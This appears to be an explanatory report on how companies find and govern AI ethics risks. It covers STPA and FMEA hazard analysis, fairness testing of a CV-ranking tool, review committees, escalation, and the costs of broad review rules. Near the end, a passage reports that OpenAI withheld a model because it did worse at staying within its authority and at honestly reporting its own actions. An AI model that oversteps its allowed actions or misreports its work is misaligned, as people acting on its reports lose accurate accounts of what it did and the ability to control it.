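A system can harm people even when every part of it works as its designers intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method from safety engineering, deals with this by examining who or what controls each part of a system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out four steps:

1. List what the people involved value and could lose, and the conditions that could lead to each loss.
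2. Draw a diagram of the controllers, which can be people, organisations or software. Show what each one controls and what feedback it gets.
3. For each action a controller can take, consider whether it would be dangerous to take it, not to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop too soon or continue too long.
4. Work out what could bring this about, such as missing feedback or a false belief about what the software can do.

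In HR's diagram, the HR director sets how much time recruiters have for each vacancy, the recruiters choose whom to interview, and the tool supplies the order in which they read. HR would find at least three risks that were not in its FMEA:

- **The tool is advisory only on paper.** If the director allows one day per vacancy, recruiters cannot read beyond the top 40, so the ranking settles who is rejected. Rismani and colleagues found a similar problem with a system designed to warn doctors of infections in premature babies. If a hospital made its doctors use the warnings, the software would in effect control part of their decisions.
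- **Nobody learns about mistaken rejections.** Recruiters see how the people they hire turn out, but never hear about the good applicants they did not read. They could be satisfied for years with a tool that ranks badly.
- **A requirement arrives too late.** The company's lawyers may say that disabled applicants need another way to apply, but only after HR has signed a contract for a tool that does not allow one.

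A good analyst might have found some of these with FMEA by treating the recruiters' reading as another step that could fail. But FMEA focuses on faults in each step, and here the software and the recruiters would all be following the company's instructions.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to software that generates images from text. They examined how developers prepare the training data, how they combine the model with safety filters, and how a film-maker might use the result. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each method for each stage. In total, the researchers identified 47 possible failures with FMEA and 47 unsafe actions with STPA, but the two sets differed. They found with both methods that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English ones, which often come from marginalised groups. They found with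 STPA, but not with FMEA, that the responsible-AI team might send its requirements to the product team too late.

This was a proof of concept, and the same person led both analyses with the same information, so the difference may not be due to the method alone. No one checked whether the predicted failures happened. The study still gives a realistic idea of the time required. Each method took 10 to 12 hours per stage, so a company with a few hundred uses would have time to apply both methods only to those with the most at stake.

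Practitioners have mixed feelings about adopting FMEA and STPA. In their earlier study, Rismani and colleagues explained each method in about five minutes to 30 people who worked on the ethical risks of AI at six companies. The participants liked the structure, but some noticed that FMEA does not prompt an analyst to consider the social setting. STPA seemed to need more training and more cooperation between teams, and one product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". These were first impressions from people who had not yet tried either method.

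Engineers developed both methods to make systems safer, and neither settles whether a system should exist. The retailer could use either to remove faults from its marketing model without questioning the model's purpose.

Some researchers have adapted hazard analysis to fairness. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, applied their version to recruitment processes at a machinery company and a public university. They found fairness hazards in up to 27% of the process elements. Staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and thought most of the proposed safeguards were suitable, though local circumstances might prevent their use. The researchers did not measure whether anyone was treated more fairly afterwards.

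The study is useful to HR because it covers the whole recruitment process, including the parts without AI, where a manager who prefers applicants who "fit in" can undo the benefit of a fair ranking. The method also has an impact rating of "none" for intentional, justified differences in treatment, such as preferring applicants with a forklift licence for a job driving forklifts, which keeps some harmless distinctions off the list of risks.

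### Past cases and the people affected

Past cases can suggest tests that a team might not think of. Given Amazon's experience, HR could add the word "women's" to a CV and see whether the score changes. The Optum case is a reason to check what the score predicts and whether that is what recruiters need to know. *RiskLens* (2026) describes software that can help find such cases by retrieving reports of earlier incidents involving systems similar to the planned one.

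However, the public record on recruitment is incomplete. People learned of Amazon's tool because insiders talked to a reporter, and most rejected applicants never find out why they failed. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) advise assessors to include harms that have never been recorded, so that they do not overlook rare but severe ones.

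People who live with a system's effects can fill some of these gaps. For the study of image software, Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. The developers' concerns included image quality and efficiency, while the artists stressed creativity and access to the medium. The researchers then added the loss of creativity and the loss of access to their STPA.

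Companies seldom carry out this kind of consultation. Most of the practitioners who helped write the fairness checklist agreed that it was important but expected it to be difficult because they lacked money and suitable research methods. In the 2022 interviews, a product manager described the cost of finding the right people, getting them into the room and explaining the project to them.

HR could start small by paying a few applicants it rejected last year, a disability organisation and an employment adviser to go through the application process and point out problems. They might mention that many people apply for shop jobs on a phone, with a CV that the software reads badly, or that disabled applicants would not ask for another way to apply if they had to disclose a disability first. HR should not rely on its own shop staff for this, because they all got through the process.

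Consultation also misses some risks. An applicant can describe how a rejection feels but cannot tell whether the tool marked her down for a career gap, so HR needs test results to find that out.

### Evidence, safeguards and the risk that remains

HR can now put specific requests to the vendor:

- What does the score predict, and whose records did the model learn from?
- How often does the tool put forward applicants from each group, including overlapping groups, and how many people were in the test?
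- Did the test involve applicants for shop jobs or similar work?
- Which CV layouts and file types does the software read badly?

Buyers may underestimate how much the number of people in the test matters. Under a common rule, a selection process is unfair if any group's success rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the vendor reports that women succeed at 85% of the men's rate. If 20 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women succeeded in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 47% to 152%, so the tool might be very unfair to women or might favour them. With 10,000 of each and the same success rates, the interval would be about 80% to 90%, and HR could be fairly confident that the tool meets the rule.

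Wilson and colleagues reviewed academic evaluations of fairness in hiring tools and found that 75% of the results included no estimate of variability. They add that the 80% threshold comes from legal precedent and tradition, and that no evidence shows that it identifies unfairness better than 70% or 90% would.

If the vendor does not answer, HR can run its own trial. For five past vacancies, two recruiters could each read all 300 CVs without seeing the ranking, then compare their choices with the tool's top 40. The recruiters have their own biases, but a strong applicant in 250th place would still be strong evidence that the ranking is flawed.

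HR then chooses safeguards for the risks it has found. It could let any applicant request a human reading without giving a reason, and have recruiters check every CV that the software could not read. To find mistaken rejections, recruiters could also read ten randomly chosen CVs from the 260 below the cutoff for each vacancy. They would have to do this before filling the interview slots, and the director would have to allow time for it.

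The random check shows how much risk remains. Recruiters would read 300 of the 7,800 low-ranked CVs each year. If 5% of those 7,800 applicants deserved an interview, recruiters would find about 15 of them, enough to reveal a problem with the tool, but miss about 375 others. HR should record that estimate alongside an estimate of how many good applicants the present method misses. The tool might still be the fairer choice, but whoever approves the purchase should know the remaining risk.

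### Can a company find every risk?

A company can come close to a complete list of its uses, but no list of a use's risks is exhaustive, so companies cannot fully meet the call in Blackman's 2020 article to identify ethical risks systematically and exhaustively. Madaio and colleagues argue that a checklist may not be able to specify in advance every step needed to find and reduce an AI system's risks, because people will use the system in ways that the checklist's designers did not expect. A system's circumstances can also change. A compliance expert in the template study gave the example of a national system for estimating people's chances in the labour market, which became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system's stated limitations had not covered this risk.

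A company can at least estimate how many risks it has missed, by the same method the retailer used for its inventory. Suppose one person finds 12 risks with FMEA and another, working separately, finds 10 with STPA, and 6 are on both lists. Together they found 16, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, so about four are missing. As with the inventory, the true number is probably higher, partly because the estimate leaves out any risk that neither method could reveal.

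In practice, HR can stop looking for risks when a new person using a new method finds nothing that would change the purchase or its safeguards. After that, it will learn of further risks mainly from the people who encounter them. Including a contact address in every rejection email would cost almost nothing and would let applicants report a suspicion that the software misread their CVs.

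## Who reviews the difficult cases, and who can stop a project?

HR at the furniture retailer now has a written account of how the ranking tool could wrong applicants, including an estimate that the tool could miss several hundred good applicants a year. Someone still has to decide whether to buy it. For most uses in the inventory, the owner can decide alone. A case is difficult when people could suffer serious harm and the evidence is unclear, or when informed colleagues disagree about how much the harm matters. Difficult cases need *escalation*, which means passing them to people with more expertise or authority.

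### Four possible reviewers

A product team can review its own work, or the company can train someone in each department, set up a central office or appoint a committee. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Reviewer | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Knows the system best, often knows little about the people it affects | Low, because the team wants to launch | Hours or days | Can change anything in its own product |
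| Trained staff in each department | Know the department's work and some ethics | Limited, because they share a boss with the team | Days | Usually advise and escalate |
| Central office | Can compare cases across the company, but learns about each system second-hand | Higher, if it has its own budget and boss | Days or weeks | Varies from advice to a veto |
| Committee | Has the widest expertise and the least time for each case | High with outside members, low if every member has sales targets | Weeks | Varies from advice to a veto |

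The marketing team understands the retailer's credit model better than anyone, but it has promised sales figures that depend on the model. The team can safely review its own work when mistakes would be small and easy to reverse, as with the wording of an email.

Blackman told SAP that companies should train staff to recognise a problem and know whom to alert, and he described an "ethical champion" who passes cases on to a committee. A champion in marketing would hear about a new model months before it appeared on any form. But the champion may hesitate to delay the marketing director's favourite campaign if the director writes her appraisal. The company can protect her by letting her escalate cases without permission and having someone outside marketing contribute to her appraisal.

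A central office depends on departments for information. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One participant described product teams that gave the ethics staff no access to a realistic version of the product, so the staff had to write their own software to collect its outputs before they could test it.

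A committee that meets 20 times a year and hears four cases at each meeting can decide 80 cases a year. The retailer has a few hundred uses, so its committee should hear only those that the owners, champions and central office cannot settle. AstraZeneca divided the work similarly, with an advisory service for staff and a board for high-risk cases.

### The three lines of defence

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". At the retailer, they would work like this:

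1. **The business owns the risk.** Marketing assesses its credit model, pays for the safeguards and answers for any harm.
2. **A risk function challenges the business.** A central ethics office sets the method, questions marketing's evidence and escalates disagreements.
3. **Internal audit checks both.** Auditors take a sample of cases, test whether marketing answered truthfully and whether the ethics office questioned the answers, and report to the board of directors.

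Under this model, marketing cannot pass responsibility for the problem to the ethics office, and the ethics office cannot review its own work. A committee can settle disputes between the two, but auditors are still needed to check, for example, whether marketing applied the conditions the committee set.

The protection is weaker when one line relies on another for its facts. Suppose marketing misses 40% of serious problems and the ethics office, using its own evidence, also misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16% of the problems (0.4 × 0.4). If the ethics office just reads marketing's summary, it will tend to miss the same problems, and the share missed by both could stay close to 40%. The ethics office therefore needs access to the system and its data.

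A small firm cannot staff three lines. Instead, the owner could write the assessment, a director from another part of the business could question it, and an outside adviser could look over a few cases each year.

### Who sits on a committee, and what can it decide?

Blackman argued in 2022 that companies need an expert AI ethics committee. In *Ethics and AI*, Blackman and Ammanath recommend four kinds of people for a senior group that leads a company's AI ethics work. Technologists judge what is feasible, lawyers check that new safeguards fit with existing ones, ethicists make the investigation thorough, and business leaders keep the safeguards affordable. This group would set the company's direction and might not rule on individual cases, but a committee that does needs the same expertise. To review the credit model, it would also need someone who knows about problem debt, such as an adviser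 from a charity.

A company may not need a committee. TechTarget warns that organisations often assume they must have one without considering what suits their risks. If the retailer had only two difficult cases a year, it could call together suitable people each time, as long as it had decided in advance who would choose them and who would have the final say.

The company also has to decide what the committee can do. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2021) distinguishes between people who must consult the committee and people who may, and treats the committee's authority as a separate question. A veto is of little use if teams can choose whether to consult the committee. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022) want the committee to have a veto and its head to sign off every AI project. With several hundred uses, the head would probably have to approve most of them without reading them,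 so a committee veto over escalated cases seems more practical.

Existing boards differ widely in their powers. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* gives the examples of Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the company's leaders. Advisers can resign in protest if a company ignores them. In June 2022, most members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned over the company's plan for drones armed with Tasers. The resignations embarrassed Axon but effectively left it without an ethics board.

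Even a committee whose decisions are binding can be dissolved by the people who created it. Candelon and colleagues recount that Google set up an eight-member external council on AI in 2019 and dissolved it after eight days. Schuett attributes the failure to opposition to some of the members. A company can make a committee harder to abolish by having the board of directors appoint its members for fixed terms and approve any change to the committee's powers.

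### One case, from marketing to the final decision

In this invented case, the retailer has created an ethics office and a committee, and marketing's credit model comes up for its first review.

The head of customer marketing, who owns the use, answers a short set of factual questions, including whether the system influences who receives a financial offer. It does, so the case goes to the department's champion. A question such as "Is this use ethically sensitive?" would have let the owner decide whether to have a review.

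The champion asks for the results of an earlier trial. Marketing had sent offers to 10,000 customers picked by the model and to 10,000 picked at random:

| Group | Accepted credit | Later missed a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by the model | 2,000 | 360 (18%) |
| Picked at random | 1,000 | 60 (6%) |

Marketing points out that 82% of the model's borrowers paid on time. The champion compares the two groups and finds that the model brought in 1,000 more borrowers, and that 300 more people missed a payment. In effect, 30% of the additional borrowers missed a payment. She passes the case to the ethics office.

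The ethics office proposes that marketing send offers only to customers whom a check shows could comfortably repay. Marketing replies that this would remove most of the extra sales, and that adults can decide for themselves whether to borrow. The office doubts that customers are deciding freely when the company has picked them because they find credit hard to refuse. More data would not settle the disagreement, so the case goes to the committee.

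The committee hears both sides and a debt adviser, and then writes down its decision:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | May marketing target credit offers at the customers most likely to accept? |
| Evidence | Trial of 20,000 offers, with 300 additional borrowers missing payments |
| Heard | Marketing, the ethics office, finance, a debt adviser |
| Decision | Refused. Marketing may offer credit to any customer who passes the repayment check |
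| Reason | The model finds people who are short of money, and the company profits from their difficulty |
| Dissent | One member would have allowed the model with a limit of one offer a year |
| Action | Head of customer marketing switches the model off within five days |
| Applies to | Any use that selects customers for credit or payment by instalments |
| Appeal | To the chief executive, within 14 days |

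The last two entries are easy to leave out. Because the company has recorded which other uses the decision covers, the finance assistant who builds an agent to chase missed instalments can find the decision and ask whether the same reasoning applies. The recorded dissent will help the next committee if the facts change.

Marketing appeals, arguing that finance already checks everyone who applies for credit. The chief executive finds that finance checks whether customers are likely to repay, and a customer who skips meals to make the payments can pass that check. She upholds the refusal. Because she is also responsible for sales, the company requires her to give the board written reasons whenever she overrules the committee. The model stays off during the appeal so that marketing doesn't gain by prolonging it.

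Letting only the project's owner appeal will push decisions towards approval, so the champion should also be able to appeal if the committee approves a use she thinks is wrong. Customers do not take part in the review, so they need a way to object too, such as being able to ask why they received an offer and complain to someone outside marketing.

### Microsoft's and Google's reviews

Microsoft and Google have both published accounts of their own review structures. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines *restricted uses*, on which the company places specific limits, and *sensitive uses*, which teams must report to its Office of Responsible AI. A use is sensitive if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of three things:

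- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras in public spaces might restrict the right of assembly.

The retailer's CV tool would clearly meet the first test. The marketing model might, depending on whether Microsoft's reviewers counted debt as a loss of life opportunities.

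Microsoft reports handling more than 450 sensitive-use cases from July 2025 to June 2026, nearly a quarter of the 1,900 or so it has handled since 2019. More than 30% of these cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous systems, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers. In the same period, staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features for review before release. Staff answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the relevant requirements.

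A Responsible AI Council of senior executives, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, sits above the reviewers and holds quarterly oversight meetings. It would face more than 110 sensitive cases at each meeting if it decided them all itself, so the reviewers must settle nearly all of them. Champions in the product groups help teams follow the rules, and the programme's leaders report regularly to a board committee.

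Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate reviews for models and for the applications that use them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications go through central expert risk reviews and specialised forums. This separation makes sense because a model that is acceptable in general can still be unsuitable for a particular use, such as advising teenagers. A council of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company also advises on the long-term risks of highly capable AI.

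Microsoft's totals show how busy its reviewers are, but not how many projects they refused or substantially changed, how long reviews took, how often an executive overruled them, or how many sensitive uses were never submitted. Google's account of its forums does not include the number of reviews.

A count of refusals would help but be hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a company refused 9 of 450 cases, or 2%. Its reviewers might be approving almost anything, or teams might be fixing problems and dropping hopeless ideas before submitting them for review. To tell which, an outsider would also need to know how many teams withdrew or redesigned a project after a reviewer objected, and to see a few examples.

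It is also unclear how much power Microsoft's reviewers have. The company writes that teams submitted the generative-AI cases "to receive guidance", which could mean advice or a condition of release. It is more explicit about its most capable models, saying it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

### What happens when ethics staff object

Interviews suggest that ethics staff often have to persuade others because they cannot give orders. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders judged teams by launches and measurable growth. Ethics staff therefore relied on personal relationships, which were broken up by frequent reorganisations that left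 one intern with three bosses in three months.

Some suffered personally for pressing a concern. One interviewee said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on". Another had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to blow the whistle, without protection, if a serious problem emerged near a launch. Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups were more likely to feel this pressure. One, a woman of colour, said that the people most invested in the work came from such groups, and that it affected them differently because they had experienced discrimination themselves.

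The study probably does not represent all ethics staff. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, although people with the most serious stories may have been the least free to tell them. A small check with product managers supports the finding that ethics teams were isolated. Of the six who answered, all at large technology companies, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

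A few interviewees worked at companies where every product had an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly liked this arrangement because it caught problems that might otherwise have been missed. Like a compulsory checklist, it also reduces the personal risk of raising a problem.

Companies still need a way for staff to raise concerns that no rule covers. Microsoft has an anonymous reporting channel and has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI. Anonymity protects people less in a small team, where colleagues can guess who complained, and it can prevent investigators from asking follow-up questions. The retailer could let staff report by name to someone outside their department, require that person to reply within a fixed time, and check a year later whether those who reported had lost responsibilities or missed promotions.

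Formal procedures do not guarantee that ethics staff have authority, however. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that when ethics staff joined a major project, they were told "You have 3 months before we ship" and that it did not matter what they found. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Across the eight companies, ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring a problem does not delay a launch.

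When they did win, they had usually argued that a law required the change, that it would make the product better, or that the company faced a public crisis. The legal argument was the most effective. One participant said that a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement among executives by calling something a legal requirement.

These arguments helped people, but they also narrowed the work. Some teams moved to legal compliance and had little time left to explain AI decisions to users or give them more control. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect the product team's main targets. One product manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it had no legal urgency and would significantly hurt the product. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum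 viable ethics", after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product a company can release.

The retailer's ethics office would also be tempted to argue against the credit model on the grounds that missed payments cost the company money, and marketing might listen. But if late fees made customers who missed payments profitable, the same argument would support keeping the model. The office can use a business argument to win a case, but it should also record the ethical reason so that the decision still stands when the finances change.

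Several of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as providers of information and thought that product managers should make the final choice. That view is reasonable, because someone who isn't responsible for a product's benefits may reject it too readily. A company can therefore give its ethics office the power to pause a project for, say, ten working days, but leave the final decision to a committee or a senior executive. The product team then has to answer the objection before it launches, and the ethics office can't block the project indefinitely.

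### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A review can stop even a major project. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

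Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One concerned whether it stayed within its authority, and the other how it reported its own actions. These are serious faults in a system that works on people's files and accounts without constant supervision.

The decision is good evidence that concerns from a company's own researchers can outweigh a launch date, which would have surprised many of the staff in the two interview studies. The news reports do not identify who made the decision or who could have reversed it, so other companies cannot easily copy the arrangement.

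OpenAI's researchers also had two advantages that ethics staff often lack. They could compare test results with those of an earlier model, whereas Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled to produce figures that product teams would accept. The researchers' safety concerns were also concerns about product quality, because a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is less useful to customers. The retailer's credit model, by contrast, did exactly what marketing had designed it to do, so stopping it required someone who objected to its purpose and had the authority to act on that objection.

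## How can a policy catch serious risks without stalling harmless work?

The furniture retailer needed a champion, an ethics office, a committee and its chief executive to settle one case about a marketing model. It cannot give every use that much attention, so it needs a rule to decide which uses get a full review. Blackman complained in Harvard Business Review that companies tend to write such rules too broadly. Simple arithmetic shows why a broad rule causes trouble even when everyone applies it correctly.

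### Why broad rules flag mostly harmless work

Three figures describe how well a rule picks out serious cases:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of serious uses that the rule flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless uses that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged uses that are serious.

Even if a rule wrongly flags only a small share of harmless uses, most of its flags can be false positives when harmless uses greatly outnumber serious ones.

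Suppose a large company has to check 1,000 uses in a year, of which 50 carry a serious ethical risk. Under a broad rule, every use that touches personal data needs a full review. Under a narrower one, a use needs a full review only if it affects what individual people are offered, paid or allowed to do. With invented numbers, the two compare like this:

| | Broad rule | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
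| Serious uses flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Harmless uses flagged, out of 950 | 380 | 38 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 4% |
| Precision | 45 ÷ 425 = 11% | 40 ÷ 78 = 51% |
| Hours, at 20 per full review | 8,500 | 1,560 |

Under the broad rule, almost nine in ten full reviews examine harmless work. The company catches five more serious uses than under the narrower rule but spends 6,940 more hours. That is about 1,390 hours, or most of one employee's working year, for each extra case. The time would be worth spending to catch another case like the Optum algorithm, but not to catch a chatbot with a rude tone.

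Precision also depends on how common serious uses are. If 200 of the 1,000 uses were serious, the broad rule's precision would be 36% at the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. If only 10 were serious, it would be 2%. A rule that works well in HR, where many uses affect people's livelihoods, may therefore produce almost only false alarms in the warehouse.

### A short check before the full review

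The company can catch most of the serious uses that the broad rule catches, in far fewer hours, by reviewing in two stages. A trained employee spends one hour screening each of the 425 flagged uses and sends 99 of them, including 42 serious ones, for full review. At 20 hours per full review, the total is 425 × 1 + 99 × 20 = 2,405 hours. This approach misses three more serious uses than the broad rule alone but takes 6,095 fewer hours. It catches two more than the narrower rule and takes about 420 extra hours for each.

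This works only if the screener can reliably tell serious uses from harmless ones. In the example, she spends an hour on each use, recognises 42 of the 45 serious ones and clears 323 of the 380 harmless ones. If she recognised only 38 of the serious ones, the company would catch fewer than under the narrower rule and still spend more.

All these figures assume that a full review recognises every serious case it receives. If reviewers recognised only 70%, as in the earlier coverage calculation, the company would catch about 32 cases with the broad rule, 28 with the narrower one and 29 with two stages. There is some reason to doubt that reviewers would recognise every case. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined how well the boards that approve technology changes worked in financial firms. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), the boards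 had approved over 90% of the major changes examined, and some had never rejected one. The changes may have been mostly sound, but the regulator questioned whether some of the boards were effective.

### False alarms in real ethics reviews

Some of the best measurements come from NeurIPS, a large AI research conference where technical reviewers can flag a paper for ethics specialists. The procedure is similar to a two-stage review, but research papers differ from company uses, so the rates measured there may not carry over.

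*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. Its percentages imply that when two specialists read a flagged paper, both found an ethical issue about 39% of the time, both found none about 35% of the time, and they disagreed about 26% of the time. Precision was therefore about 39% if both specialists have to see a problem and 65% if one is enough. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless papers that were flagged, was only about 1% to 2%. Some of the false alarms were papers that reviewers disliked for other reasons, such as poorly presented results.

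The next year's figures are similar. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that specialists confirmed a problem in 31 of 81 flagged papers about datasets (38%) and judged 29 of the 31 problems serious or severe. In the main part of the conference, at least 103 of 419 flagged papers had no apparent issue.

The reviewers probably also missed most of the papers that did have a problem. In 2021 the organisers sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). If every flag was correct, each committee found about 13% of the papers with a problem. If half the flags were mistaken but the three shared ones were correct, each found about a quarter. Three papers are too few for a precise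 estimate, but a company whose staff decide for themselves what to flag should expect to miss many problems. The organisers found some of the missed papers late in the process by searching for set terms, such as the names of datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons.

Over 100 of the main-track flags in 2022 also came without a reason, and ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for reviewers of research on language technology, say that a "huge majority" of flags lack one. In 2023 the organisers of NeurIPS required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern. The share of main-track papers flagged then fell from 3.48% to 3.20%, according to NeurIPS (2023). This is weak evidence that the requirement helped, because the share fell much further for dataset papers, from 25% to 11%, and the organisers mention the requirement only for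 the main track. Their counts for 2022 also differ from those published that year. A company should still require a reason, because it takes a minute to write and saves the next reviewer from guessing.

### What too many flags do to reviewers

Under the narrower rule, the company needs 78 full reviews a year. One reviewer with 1,600 working hours can complete 80, so one seems to be enough. However, cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others, so a queue builds up whenever several come at once. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and widely varying review times,

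average wait = average review time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of working time for which the reviewer is busy. At 80 reviews a year, one review takes about 0.65 weeks.

| Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | Under a week |
| 80% | 2.6 weeks |
| 90% | 6 weeks |
| 97.5% (78 reviews a year) | 25 weeks |

A second reviewer who shared the queue would cut the 25-week wait to a day or two. These figures are long-run averages. If every review took exactly 20 hours, the waits would be half as long, but they would still lengthen sharply near full capacity. Filling a reviewer's free afternoons with other work may therefore add weeks to every launch.

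Teams also change their behaviour when they have to wait. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which summarises a research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by outside boards slowed teams down, with no evidence that it reduced failures. Teams released larger batches of changes less often, which made each release riskier. A marketing team facing a long queue might similarly submit five uses as one. DORA recommends replacing the boards with checks by colleagues and automated tests. This suits software, where colleagues have every reason to find faults, better than it suits the marketing model, whose faults were helping the whole team meet its sales targets.

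Research on prescribing software suggests, again by analogy, that too many warnings can also wear out people's attention. This software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings. Experts judged between 29% and 100% of these overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Doctors in some hospitals were therefore mostly dismissing false alarms, while those in others were often dismissing warnings that mattered.

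In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians disregard alerts, using more than a million reminders about recommended care sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and repeated reminders about the same patient were also associated with lower acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. The study was observational, so something else about the visits may explain part of the effect. If the finding carries over to ethics reviews, a company should worry less about how many uses a reviewer sees and more about how many warnings its form produces for each use.

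### When is a review worth its cost?

A company should review a use when

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of a serious problem, *f* is the chance that a review leads to a fix, *L* is the loss that the fix would avoid, and *C* is the cost of the review and the delay. Suppose a review takes $1,600 of staff time and the delay costs $2,400, so *C* is $4,000. If a serious problem would do $500,000 of harm and reviews fix half of the problems, a review is worthwhile when *p* is above 4,000 ÷ (0.5 × 500,000), or 1.6%.

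The broad rule should be judged by the serious uses it catches that the narrower rule would miss. Of all the uses it flags, 11% are serious, which is well above the threshold, but the company could have caught most of those with the narrower rule. If the narrower rule's 78 flags are all among the broad rule's 425, the broad rule adds 347 flags, of which five are serious. That is 1.4%, just below the threshold, so the company should not give all 347 uses a full review. If the typical loss were $1 million, the threshold would fall to 0.8% and reviewing them all would be justified.

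*f* is easy to forget and can be low. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers that reviewers at another AI conference, ICLR, had flagged on ethical grounds and that were later published or submitted elsewhere. Of 446 such papers, 217 had no change related to the concern, 153 changed mainly the wording, and 76, or 17%, changed the methods or procedures. An *f* of 17% would raise the threshold in the example from 1.6% to 4.7%.

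Once the ICLR reviewers had rejected a paper, they had no leverage over its authors. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. The figure may also be too low, because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned after a flag. Reviewers who keep their leverage seem to do better. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes, and it eventually gave all eight final acceptance. A company that checks whether teams have met its conditions may therefore prevent more harm than one that spends the same hours on extra reviews.

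The decision rule has serious limits. The loss often falls on outsiders, such as a good applicant whom the CV tool rejects, so *L* has to include their losses as well as the company's. Even then, if the company measures harm in lost income, it will count the same injustice as smaller when the victim is badly paid.

Some wrongs, such as sex discrimination, should not be tolerated even when the victims are few and a review is expensive. For these, a company should skip the calculation and either ban the practice or always review it. The formula is only for deciding whether to look for a problem, not for justifying a harmful use because its benefits are large.

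The inputs are also guesses. If each owner could choose *p*, an owner in a hurry would choose a value just below the threshold. The company should apply the formula centrally, using rough figures for whole categories of use, to decide which ones need review.

### From a value to a testable trigger

Nobody can tell what a rule as broad as "Do not use AI unfairly" excludes. Depending on how cautious or hurried they are, managers might stop every use of AI in HR or none. In an interview with the business news site BRINK, Blackman advised companies to tie each value to things that are "just off the table". For example, he said, a company that values privacy will never sell anyone's data to a third party.

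A ban of this kind is easy to check but also easy to sidestep. A company that swaps customer data for advertising space has not sold it. The retailer therefore needs a few bans for clear cases and a set of triggers that send the neighbouring cases to a reviewer. It could write:

**Because we value fairness, we never**

- lower anyone's chance of a job, a shift or credit because of their sex, ethnicity, religion or disability;
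- choose whom to offer credit by signs that they are short of money.

**A use needs a full review if the answer to any of these questions is yes:**

1. Does its output affect who gets a job, a shift, a promotion, credit or a refund, or the order in which staff consider them?
2. Does it single out people who may find it hard to refuse, such as children or people who are ill or in debt?
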